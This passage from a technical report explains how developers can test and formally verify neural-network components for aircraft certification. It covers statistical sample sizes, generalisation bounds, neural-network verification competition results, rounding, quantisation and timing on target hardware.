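Hoeffding's inequality requires far more samples than necessary when errors are rare. Showing that a failure probability is below 10⁻³ would require about 1.5 million samples without a failure, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. Pai notes that a normal approximation could reduce the number of images if its assumptions hold. For a true miss rate of 10%, it would require roughly 6,800 images instead of 26,393.

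*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses an approximation of this kind. The measured rate must be below the limit by at least the margin of error, which is a multiple of the square root of the measured rate divided by n. But if the test finds no failures, this margin is zero, no matter how few tests the team has run. The zero-failure formula avoids this problem.

### Frames, situations and flight hours

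These formulas all require independent tests, and a video contains far fewer of those than it does frames. Suppose a network makes no errors on an hour of video showing 60 one-minute approaches to a runway. At 30 frames a second, the hour contains 108,000 frames. If every frame were an independent test, the developer could claim an error probability below 2.8×10⁻⁵. But if the frames within each approach are nearly identical, the hour contains only 60 independent tests, which support a limit of about 5%.

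The effective number of independent tests usually lies between the number of approaches and the number of frames. A common correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames in each approach and r is the correlation between their errors. Here m is 1,800, so even a correlation of 0.1 makes the 108,000 frames equivalent to about 600 independent ones. The developer can also treat each recorded sequence as a single test, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* allows. Even then, 60 approaches may amount to fewer than 60 independent tests if they all took place at one airport on one sunny afternoon.

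An error rate per frame also differs from the failure rate per flight hour that the safety assessment uses. If the network gave a false alarm on one frame in 100,000 and the system passed each one on, the crew would get roughly one false alert per hour. Keeping false alerts below 10⁻⁵ per hour would require fewer than about one such error in ten billion frames. Designers therefore make the system wait for several detections before it sounds the alert. This removes errors that last a single frame, but a shadow that looks like a suitcase for two seconds will still trigger an alert.

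The hourly rate of misses depends on how often the aircraft meets an obstacle, because the network can miss an obstacle only when there is one. Suppose an aircraft meets an obstacle once in 10,000 flight hours and the limit on misses is 10⁻⁵ an hour. The component may then miss one obstacle in ten, and the developer could demonstrate this by testing it on 29 independent obstacles with no misses. If obstacles were ten times as common, the component could miss only one in 100, and the developer would need 299 obstacles with no misses. A modest test campaign can therefore support a low hourly rate, but only if the estimate of how often obstacles occur is sound.

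### Test data that differ from operation

A measured miss rate applies to the mix of conditions in the test data. Suppose the network misses 6% of obstacles in fog and 1% in clear weather. If 10% of the test images show fog, the measured miss rate is 1.5%, which meets a limit of 2%. At an airport where 40% of take-offs are in fog, the same network would miss 3%.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes it as common for existing test cases to have a distribution that doesn't match operation. Labelling the existing images more precisely is easier than building a new representative set. Once every image has a label for fog, the team can calculate the rate for each condition and weight it by how often the condition occurs. The weighted result is only as reliable as the smallest group that matters, so 12 images of wet runways at dusk would still be too few to learn much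 about that condition.

Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues describe the audit scheme of the inspection company TÜV Austria in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (2025). The scheme requires a precise statistical definition of the system's operating domain, a minimum performance level based on risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. In their audits, they often found poorly defined domains and leakage between training and test data.

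Leakage can happen even when the training and test sets share no data point, as EASA's *Concept Paper* requires for safety-related applications. Two neighbouring frames of a video are different data points but almost the same picture. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a network that has merely memorised its training images will score well. Splitting the data by flight or by airport avoids this.

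Label errors limit how low a failure rate a developer can measure. Suppose a team runs 300,000 tests to demonstrate a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁵, and one label in 1,000 is wrong. A perfect network would disagree with about 300 labels, so someone would have to examine every disagreement to learn whether any is a real failure. This review would still miss cases in which the network and the label are wrong in the same way.

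Reusing a test set also makes it more likely that a version passes by chance. If a team tests 20 versions of a network that are all exactly at the permitted limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is up to 64%. If the versions were fixed in advance, the team can correct for this by dividing the 5% by 20. For a limit of 10⁻³, this only raises the required number of failure-free tests from about 3,000 to about 6,000.

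This correction no longer works once engineers look at the failed images and adjust the training to suit them. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set and require a new one. Cima and colleagues allow a team to evaluate several models on the test data if it controls the process carefully. For example, the team can give the test set to a separate group that reports only "pass" or "fail" and counts the attempts.

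### Covering the operating conditions in pairs

The data for statistical tests follow the conditions of normal operation, so they contain few unusual combinations of conditions. A developer can test these separately using the pairwise coverage of the ODD described earlier. Ten parameters with four ranges each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations but only 720 pairs of ranges. Each image covers 45 of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least 16 images, and about 30 well-chosen ones are usually enough.

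The method comes from conventional software testing, where a fault often depends on only one or two settings. There is less reason to expect this of a network. It might handle any two of a low sun, a wet runway and a dark object, but miss the object when all three occur together. The same ten parameters have 7,680 combinations of three ranges. Thirty images can cover at most 3,600 of these, so more than half go untested.

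Covering a pair once also gives almost no information about the error rate for that pair. To show a failure probability below 10⁻³ for each pair separately, the developer would need about 3,000 failure-free tests of each. Because every image counts towards 45 pairs, the total could be as low as 48,000 images, still far more than 30. Even then, the ranges may be too wide. If "visibility from 3,000 to 5,000 metres" is one range, all its test images might show a visibility of 4,900 metres.

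A set of images chosen for coverage also gives a poor estimate of the overall miss rate, because it deliberately over-represents rare combinations. In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues describe this as a necessary trade-off between representing operation faithfully and including rare cases. A developer can avoid the trade-off in testing by keeping one set that follows the operational distribution and another for unusual combinations, and reporting their results separately.

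### Generalisation bounds

Above DAL D, EASA requires a generalisation bound. The developer calculates it under objective LM-04 and checks it against the test data under LM-14.

EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between the error on the training data and the expected error in operation. A bound on the gap has the form "the gap is smaller than ε with probability greater than 1 − δ", where the probability is over the training sets the team could have collected. If a network misses 1% of obstacles in training and the bound is 2 percentage points, the developer can expect it to miss no more than 3% in operation, as long as operating conditions match those in the training data.

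Classical bounds depend on how flexible the model is. The best-known measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of examples that a family of models could sort into two classes in every possible way. For a family with VC dimension d and N training examples, EASA gives this bound:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million examples, the gap is less than about 9 percentage points at 95% confidence. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions. With a VC dimension of one million, even ten million examples give a bound of about 55 points, which is useless for a requirement of 5%. Bringing the bound down to one point would take about 120 billion examples.

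The bound is loose because it must hold for every model in the family and every distribution of data. The family includes networks that have memorised their training images and fail on everything else. Training may well have produced a much better network, but the formula does not factor that in.

EASA acknowledges that generalization bounds for large models are often too large unless there is an unreasonable amount of training data. It mentions compressing the model as one way to improve them. Theory has advanced since, but Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026, abstract on ServiceNow AI Research's *Generalization Guarantees* page) still describe bounds for deep learning as typically uninformative, impossible to compute or limited to particular classes of model.

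EASA's alternative is a bound calculated from the test data, such as Hoeffding's. This bound does not depend on the model's complexity, but the developer needs a large test set as well as a large training set. It also makes LM-14 partly redundant, because a bound calculated from the test data cannot fail a check against the same data. To keep the two objectives distinct, a developer could calculate the bound on one part of the test set and check it on another.

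### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting objectives such as LM-04. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out and reported in May 2024. They worked on three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and imitating the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

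Galibert and colleagues report that the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks, which gave some confidence that performance on the test data would persist, but inconclusive for deep networks. The bounds also varied with the network's architecture, so a finding about one kind of network did not carry over to others. According to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's full report, bounds calculated before training appeared larger than those calculated afterwards. Some measures based on the size of the weights gave better values for networks that generalised worse.

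This makes LM-04 easiest to meet for a small network that imitates a table, because the table already gives an expected output for every entry. Developers need LM-04 more for a large network that interprets camera images, but that network has no such table.

The full report also points out that the bounds depend on strong assumptions about how well the data represent operation, and that real data do not satisfy them. These assumptions are hard to check. None of the methods the project tried measured completeness or representativeness directly, and all of them needed expert judgement. An objective measure would require knowing the true distribution of conditions, which the developer is usually trying to find out.

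In the full report, the MLEAP consortium therefore proposes supplementing bounds with "generalisation assurance". The developer would also use statistical tests to compare models, simulate different operating conditions, attach confidence intervals to individual predictions and analyse the remaining errors. Analysing the errors is probably the most valuable of these steps, because a network with a good overall error rate can still fail most of the time under a particular condition. The consortium adds that even a 1% margin of error may be unacceptable for critical uses.

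### The limit on testing for very low failure rates

No test campaign can show that the most severe failures are as rare as required. The table applies the zero-failure formula to EASA's probability limits for large aeroplanes, treating each flight hour as an independent test.

| Worst failure | Limit per flight hour | Hours without a failure | Time for one aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
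| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Testing with a fleet shortens these times, but not by enough. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about eight years to reach 30 million hours and more than 800 years to reach three billion.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected two apparent shortcuts. The first is to record how the time between failures grows as engineers remove faults and extrapolate from the trend, but the extrapolation would have to extend far beyond the data. The second is to run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by voting. The combined failure rate is very low if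 the programs fail independently, but showing that they do would take as much testing as showing the low rate directly.

Other evidence can reduce the number of tests needed. An assessor who has reviewed the design and the development process may already be confident in the software before the tests begin. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the software has no faults and allows a 10% chance that it fails at exactly the limit. Reaching 95% confidence then takes about 0.75/p tests without a failure instead of 3/p. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ an hour, that is still 750 million hours of testing.

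A single failure can also undo this kind of confidence. In the example, it proves that the software has a fault, and no number of later successes can restore the assessor's belief that it has none. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) finds a similar effect for a function that monitors the safety of a self-driving vehicle. Without failures, assessors with different conservative starting assumptions need the same number of correct classifications to reach 95% confidence. After one failure, under one set of these assumptions, no finite number of further successes restores that confidence.

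This reply helps conventional software more than learned components. A reviewer can reasonably believe that a short, well-checked program has no faults, but hardly anyone would believe that of a network that interprets camera images, since its requirement allows it to miss a certain proportion of obstacles.

Another response is to require less of any single component. Conventional software reaches DAL A without a measured failure rate. EASA does want measured rates for learned components, but it currently limits them to DAL C, which keeps most of the targets at 10⁻⁵ an hour or above. Designers can reduce the amount of testing further if the component acts only in rare situations. If an aircraft meets one obstacle in 10,000 flight hours, even a limit of 10⁻⁹ misses an hour becomes 10⁻⁵ misses per obstacle, and demonstrating that takes about 300,000 obstacles without a miss. Such a test is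 expensive but conceivable, especially with simulated images. The same reduction doesn't apply to false alarms, because the network can raise one whenever the camera is on.

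## Proving properties of a neural network

A test shows what a network does with one input, while a proof can cover every input in a region, even if the region contains far more inputs than anyone could test. The statements researchers prove about networks have a common form: for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y. Engineers choose X and Y, and a program called a verifier tries to prove the statement or find a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y.

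The two-neuron network described earlier, which computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and y must never fall below −0.5. Then X is a square, and Y contains every number greater than or equal to −0.5.

### Bound propagation

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could produce:

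1. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so the first neuron's output h1 does too.
2. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the second neuron's output h2 lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output y = h1 − h2 therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

This range extends below −0.5, so the method fails to prove the requirement, but it doesn't show that the network violates it either. The output can't be −1, because that would need h1 to be 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0, and h2 to be 1, which happens only when x1 is 1. Interval arithmetic includes −1 because it treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs.

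Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Since x1 + x2 is never negative in this square, h1 is simply x1 + x2. For the second neuron, a straight line can replace ReLU: whenever z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Subtracting this upper limit on h2 gives

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5

The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −0.5. This is exactly the limit, so the calculation proves the requirement. If the limit had been −0.4, the calculation would have been inconclusive again.

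### Splitting into cases

Exact search uses the fact that a ReLU neuron either passes its input on unchanged or returns zero. Once the verifier fixes which of the two each neuron does, the network reduces to a linear formula. In the example only the second neuron is undecided, so there are two cases:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0.
- If x1 < x2, then y = x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.

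The cases cover the whole square, so y is never below 0. Given enough time, such a search always ends in a proof or a counterexample, but each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases.

Most verifiers therefore combine the two methods in a procedure called branch and bound. They calculate bounds first and split only if the bounds are inconclusive. Then they calculate bounds for each part and drop the parts where the bounds prove the requirement.

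A verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. If it cuts the example's square into quarters, interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of at least −0.5 in each, which is enough. This works well for networks with few inputs. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but halving every number in even a tiny colour image would give far too many to check.

A proof covers only the stated property. Suppose training had gone wrong in the way described earlier, so that the second neuron computes ReLU(x1 − 3·x2). The output would still never be below 0, so a verifier would confirm the requirement for the faulty network. To expose the fault, engineers would need another property, such as y ≤ 2·x2, which holds for the intended network. The faulty network violates it at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, where it returns 1.5 instead of 1.

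### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Researchers have tried nearly every verifier on the networks that approximate the tables of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Each of the 45 networks has about 13,000 parameters and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The five inputs describe the state of the two aircraft, such as the distance between them. The five outputs are scores for possible advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

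In 2017 Guy Katz and four colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities to networks with ReLU neurons. They checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Researchers later checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, a total of 186 verification problems.

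*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. The competition gave tools 116 seconds for each problem. Three tools solved all 186 problems, and the winner needed only about two seconds for many of them.

The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample doesn't necessarily mean the aircraft would collide, because the situation may never arise or the advisory may still be adequate. But unlike a poor average score, it gives engineers an exact input to investigate.

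### What current verifiers can prove

The competition has taken place every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. The table shows the main track results for 2026 beside those for 2025, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A tool called α,β-CROWN won in both years.

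| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools with results | 7 | 13 |
| Sets of problems | 16 | 24 |
| Problems | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Solved by the winner | 2,575 (95%) | 3,164 (94%) |

The 2026 organisers added harder sets, so the slight fall doesn't mean that the tools got worse. The totals also depend heavily on one easy set. Nearly a third of the problems in 2026 concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and the winner solved all of them. Without that set, the winner's share of problems solved falls to 91%. A problem also counts as solved when a tool finds a counterexample, as the winner did in 1,182 of its 3,164 answers.

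Results for individual sets are more useful to a developer:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the winner in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Classifiers for small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
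| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

VGG-16 was the largest network in either year, but a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves few neurons undecided. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the people who proposed those problems had removed the easy ones.

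### Which requirements fit the form

A verifier can check only requirements that engineers can state as a region X and a set Y. The table sorts example allocated requirements by whether they can be stated this way.

| Requirement | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| The braking command never exceeds 6 m/s² | Yes, X is every valid input |
| No "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is close ahead and approaching | Yes, X is a range of positions and speeds |
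| More wear never lengthens a part's predicted life | Yes, as a comparison of two inputs |
| Slight camera noise never changes the result | Yes, but only around chosen images |
| Find every object over half a metre across | No, nobody can define X in terms of pixels |
| Miss at most 5% of such objects | No, the rate depends on how often each kind of image occurs |
| Respond within 0.6 seconds | No, it concerns the processor as well as the network |

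Limits on outputs are the easiest properties to state. Monotonic behaviour, in which the output moves in only one direction as an input rises, is a little harder to state because it involves two inputs. The verifier has to analyse two copies of the network together and show that the copy with the higher input never gives the lower output. The competition's old format for writing properties could not express this directly, but the version introduced in 2026 can.

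The 2026 competition included 50 problems about monotonic behaviour in the ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Ladner and colleagues don't describe the individual properties, so it is unclear whether a safe collision-avoidance system would need them. Still, a network can match a table closely on average while its output reverses direction in many places.

Requirements are easiest to state as provable properties when each input to the network is a physical quantity. An engineer can write "distance below 1,500 metres" as a limit on one number, but can't translate "detect the runway" into limits on pixel values in the same way.

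### Local stability around sample images

For vision models, researchers usually prove a narrower property called local stability. They take a sample image that the network classifies correctly and define X as every image in which no pixel differs from the sample by more than a small amount. Y contains the outputs that give the same answer as the sample.

The region that one proof covers can be enormous. In the vision-transformer problems, each of an image's 3,072 brightness values can go down by one step out of 255, stay the same or go up by one step. One proof therefore covers up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits.

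But a real camera would produce hardly any of these images. If the sun goes behind a cloud, most pixels change by far more than one step, and the new image lies outside the region. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, but an aircraft rolling at 80 knots moves about 1.4 metres between frames at 30 frames a second.

Local proofs support a detection requirement because they strengthen each test. If a network finds a suitcase in a test image, a proof can show that slight sensor noise would not have made it miss the suitcase. Proofs for 10,000 test images would therefore cover a region around each image instead of only the image itself. They don't establish the requirement, however, because nearly all the images that the camera will record lie outside those regions. The developer still needs a representative sample and the statistical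 methods described in the previous section.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof. Ladner and colleagues list results for several networks trained to make proofs easier. One of them classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and the winning tool could prove stability for 66.0% of all the test images when each brightness value was allowed to change by two steps. For about 11% of the images, the network was right but a counterexample existed, and for another 6.6% it was right but the tool ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

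A network of the same design, trained to withstand eight steps, got only 57.2% of the images right, and proofs covered 35.5%. Training for stability can therefore reduce accuracy. If a developer trained the runway camera's network this way, they might gain proofs about noise, but the network might miss more obstacles.

Another approach makes the region more realistic by generating the images. In one set of problems, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Researchers joined the controller to a second network that generates the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers for other variations in the scene. The combined network has only four inputs, so a verifier can cover a range of positions, and nine tools solved all 60 problems in 2026. The proofs apply only to generated images, and nobody has proved that the generator can produce everything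 a real camera might see.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, a processor calculates (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 as 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it correctly gets 1. A network could therefore satisfy a property in exact arithmetic and violate it on the aircraft's processor.

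Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier's own calculations. The linear bound for the two-neuron network was exactly −0.5. With more complicated weights, a verifier might calculate −0.5 when the true bound is −0.50000001, and wrongly report that the property is proved.

In 2025, the competition's organisers found that a counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the tools twice. They counted 62 wrong answers when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly, and 495 when it could fall short by up to a millionth. Most of the wrong answers in both counts came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't guarantee valid proofs.

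For 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If a counterexample's output came within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool that found it got its points, but the organisers didn't use that counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong. They acknowledge that the result in borderline cases still depends on the computer that runs the network.

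A developer can deal with rounding in two ways. One is to use a verifier that accounts for it. PyRAT, a French tool, does so on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors, according to its developers. The other is to prove a stricter property than the requirement. The two-neuron network's output never goes below 0 in exact arithmetic, so it stays within the required limit of −0.5 as long as rounding changes it by no more than 0.5. Either way, the proof has to be about the inference model, because conversion may change the weights.

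### Trusting the proof tool

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A reported proof is much harder to check, and a false one could lead to a faulty component entering service. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong, 1,135 in total. Of these, 955 came from Agate, an early prototype with a bug that made its counterexamples invalid, so most of the wrong answers are less serious than false proofs would be. The total doesn't separate invalid counterexamples from false proofs.

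A set of 50 problems from 2025 gives clearer evidence. Its designers hid a counterexample in every problem, so any reported proof was probably due to a bug. NeuralSAT, which finished second overall that year, reported 12 proofs, and CORA, which finished fourth, reported 18. Both tools received points for these proofs under the exact scoring rule.

False proofs are harder to detect when nobody knows the right answers. In the 2026 competition, the tool ACT, which placed tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the competition had little chance of exposing a false one because the people who proposed the problem set had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples.

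An aircraft manufacturer can't rely on a tool's place in a competition. DO-178C and its companion standard for tools, DO-330, require a developer to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a verification task and nobody checks its output. At DAL C, a tool that can overlook an error but can't introduce one falls into the lightest of five qualification levels. The main task at that level is to show that the tool does what its users need, and testing it on problems with known answers would help. The competition has 100 such problems, half with counterexamples and half without. In 2026 the organisers marked 14 of SuperSimple's answers to these problems as wrong.

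The lightest level depends little on how developers wrote the tool. This may matter for tools such as Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Vibecheck finished second in 2026 with no wrong answers in the main track, but a good record on known problems can't rule out a false proof on a new one.

Developers could also have a verifier write out its proof in steps that a much smaller program can check. They would then need to qualify only the checker. Researchers have built verifiers that produce such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Running two verifiers and comparing their answers is simpler, but the two may share code. For example, α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple use the same library to calculate bounds, so a bug in that library could affect both.

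### What EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded

EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied formal methods, the general name for mathematical proof techniques in engineering, in a project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023. They applied the methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, to help plan maintenance on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods can assess a model's stability and robustness, and whether it behaves as intended. The partners also used them with statistical techniques to assess the quality of the data.

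Collins wanted the methods to have a formal place in certification. In a presentation, Cofer (2023) said the project proposed them as anticipated means of compliance for several of EASA's key objectives. EASA, however, says the report does not recommend any specific method or tool, and that the tools' scalability and applicability need further development before developers can use them on machine-learning applications.

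The bearing network was a favourable case. Its inputs are sensor readings over time, so engineers can state what should happen when a reading rises. Collins also contributed three networks for estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts to the competition, with properties of three kinds:

- **Robustness.** The estimate stays stable when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- **Monotonic behaviour.** The estimate moves in the right direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20%.
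- **If-then rules.** The estimate stays within an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges.

In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 of these problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. For networks of this size, scalability no longer seems to be the obstacle that EASA described in 2023.

Scale remains an obstacle for networks that process camera images. The competition's object-detection problems use images 52 pixels wide and a deliberately simplified network, and the winner solved 66 of the 72 problems. The runway camera in the earlier example produces images 8,000 pixels wide. Even if a verifier could handle images that large, its proofs would cover only small changes to sample images. A developer can therefore use the proofs to supplement the requirements-based tests of the inference model, but not to replace them.

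## Verifying the component on its hardware and inside the system

Developers train networks on large computers and usually can't install them on an aircraft unchanged. Engineers convert the network to a format that the aircraft's processor can run, often compress it to save time and memory, and connect it to a camera, filters and the rest of the warning system. Any of these steps can change the network's inputs or outputs, so good results for the trained model aren't enough to show that the component meets its allocated requirements.

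According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers have to wait until after integration to check whether the implemented model still matches the trained one, because they can't establish this at the level of a single hardware or software item. The FAA puts particular weight on this stage. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that it worries the draft industry standard emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed product. It expects evidence about the deployed system, such as its expected error and how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input.

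### How compression can change an answer

Quantisation, a common form of compression, stores a network's numbers with less precision. Suppose the last step of the obstacle network combines two intermediate values, a and b, into a score of 0.62·a − 0.57·b, and the network reports an object if the score is above zero. Engineers quantise this step by rounding both weights to the nearest tenth, which gives 0.6·a − 0.6·b.

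| a | b | Score before | Score after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.60 | The network still reports the object |
| 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 | The network no longer reports the object |

Engineers normally use finer steps than this (an 8-bit number has 256 possible values), but they round millions of weights, and the small errors can add up.

The change matters only for scores near the threshold. If a and b always lie between 0 and 2, rounding lowers the score by at most 0.1, so the network can't miss an object that scored above 0.1 before rounding. In practice, scores near the threshold often belong to small, distant or blurred objects. Suppose the test images contain 10,000 obstacles, including 200 small and distant ones. The trained network misses ten of those 200, which is the permitted limit of 5%. If quantisation makes it miss four more of them, their miss rate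 rises to 7% and breaks the requirement, while the overall miss rate rises by only 0.04 percentage points.

EASA allows optimisations during implementation only if they leave the model's behaviour and performance unchanged. Any that change them have to go back to the training stage, where the resulting model goes through the same tests as the trained model. EASA gives quantisation as an example of an optimisation that may affect behaviour, but it lists the choice of arithmetic, such as fixed-point numbers, among the permitted ones. Switching to fixed-point numbers is usually a form of quantisation, so the developer has to classify a technique by measuring its effect rather than by its name.

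### Objectives IMP-06 to IMP-11

Under IMP-06, the developer verifies that conversion and optimisation have not harmed the model's properties. This requires a list of the properties to preserve and a tolerance for differences between the two versions' outputs. A tolerance on scores alone isn't enough, because with a tolerance of 0.1 both rows of the example would pass, even though the network lost an object in one of them. The developer could also limit how many decisions may change. EASA expects specialised methods such as formal proof to be necessary here. The calculation that rounding lowers the score by at most 0.1 is a very small formal proof.

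IMP-07 concerns differences, such as in mathematical libraries, between the computers used for training and those used to verify the inference model. It doesn't apply if the developer verifies all the model's properties on the target hardware, which may be simpler. At 0.6 seconds an image, the 26,393 images that Pai calculated for the emergency braking system would take about 4.4 hours to process.

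For IMP-08, the developer repeats the performance measurement on the test data with the converted model, gives the result to the safety engineers and explains any difference from the trained model's result. Comparing only the totals could hide changes caused by conversion. For example, both versions could miss 200 obstacles, but not the same ones.

IMP-09 and IMP-10 repeat the stability and robustness tests on the inference model. The stability tests apply small disturbances, such as sensor noise, across the whole ODD. The robustness tests use adverse conditions, such as snow and fog, and inputs unlike the training data. For the trained model, EASA also asks for adversarial cases, which testers design to disrupt the model without deriving them from a requirement. EASA doesn't ask for these cases for the inference model, but developers would still benefit from searching for them again, because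 the two versions may be vulnerable to different inputs.

Requirements-based tests of the constituent follow under IMP-11, first on its target hardware and then connected to its sensors and neighbouring subsystems. Connecting the parts can reveal faults that none of them has alone. For example, the camera might send colours in the order red, green, blue while the network reads them as blue, green, red. Each would pass its own tests, but every orange suitcase would appear blue in the network's input.

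At DAL D, where IMP-06 and IMP-07 appear to be optional, a developer has to test the converted model but doesn't have to show what the conversion changed.

### Timing on the target processor

A network with fixed weights does nearly the same arithmetic for every image, so its running time usually depends little on what the image shows. Most of the variation comes from other programs that share the processor and from the software that interprets the output, which may take longer when the network reports many objects. Testers should therefore measure running time on crowded scenes with the processor fully loaded. EASA also warns that an attacker could design inputs to increase the computing time.

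Even then, the longest time they measure may not be the longest possible. Engineers can calculate an upper limit by analysing the code and the processor, but they need detailed knowledge of both. This analysis is difficult for graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly. EASA notes that existing hardware guidance doesn't cover the peculiarities of GPUs, such as complex interference between tasks.

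*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous et al., 2024) describes these difficulties in a ground-based system that uses a radar and a camera to look for intruding drones. The paper reports a development process that follows part of the draft industry standard, but not an approval, despite its title. The network must classify at least 90% of objects correctly in the two nearer zones and 80% in the farthest, miss fewer than 20% of drones, and deliver its result within 50 milliseconds.

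| Version | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, 32-bit numbers | Too slow |
| Ordinary processor, 16-bit fixed-point numbers | Half the time for the layer measured, but still too slow overall |
| GPU, 32-bit numbers | 26 ms |
| GPU, 32-bit numbers, cheaper type of layer | 20 ms |
| GPU, 16-bit numbers, cheaper type of layer | 15 ms |

Belcaid and colleagues conclude that the GPU versions meet the time limit, but their timings appear to cover only part of an image. To keep distant drones visible, the component cuts each image of the farthest zone into eight overlapping tiles and runs the network on each. At 15 milliseconds a tile, running the eight tiles one after another would take 120 milliseconds, more than twice the limit. Images of the nearer zones need only three tiles, which would take 45 milliseconds. Processing tiles in batches brought no improvement, and the paper gives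 no time for a whole image.

The paper also doesn't give the network's accuracy before and after the change to 16-bit numbers, so a reader can't tell whether the faster version misses more drones. The network may also have trained on near copies of its test images. In the original images, 70% of the objects were in a narrow area near the centre, so the researchers created new images with the objects in other places, more than tripling the data. They split the data into training and test sets after this step, and they don't mention keeping all versions of an image in the same set.

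The researchers treat code more thoroughly. The GPU versions relied on an Nvidia library whose code nobody outside the company can inspect. The researchers replaced its most important routine with their own, which was slower but, by their account, fast enough. They acknowledge that traceability still ends at Nvidia's drivers.

### Tests in the laboratory, in simulation and in flight

Once the component runs on its hardware, engineers can test it with more and more of the real system around it.

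| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Timing, interfaces and the response to faults | Artificial inputs may differ from those of the real sensor |
| Closed-loop simulation | How errors build up when the output affects later inputs | Results depend on the simulator's realism |
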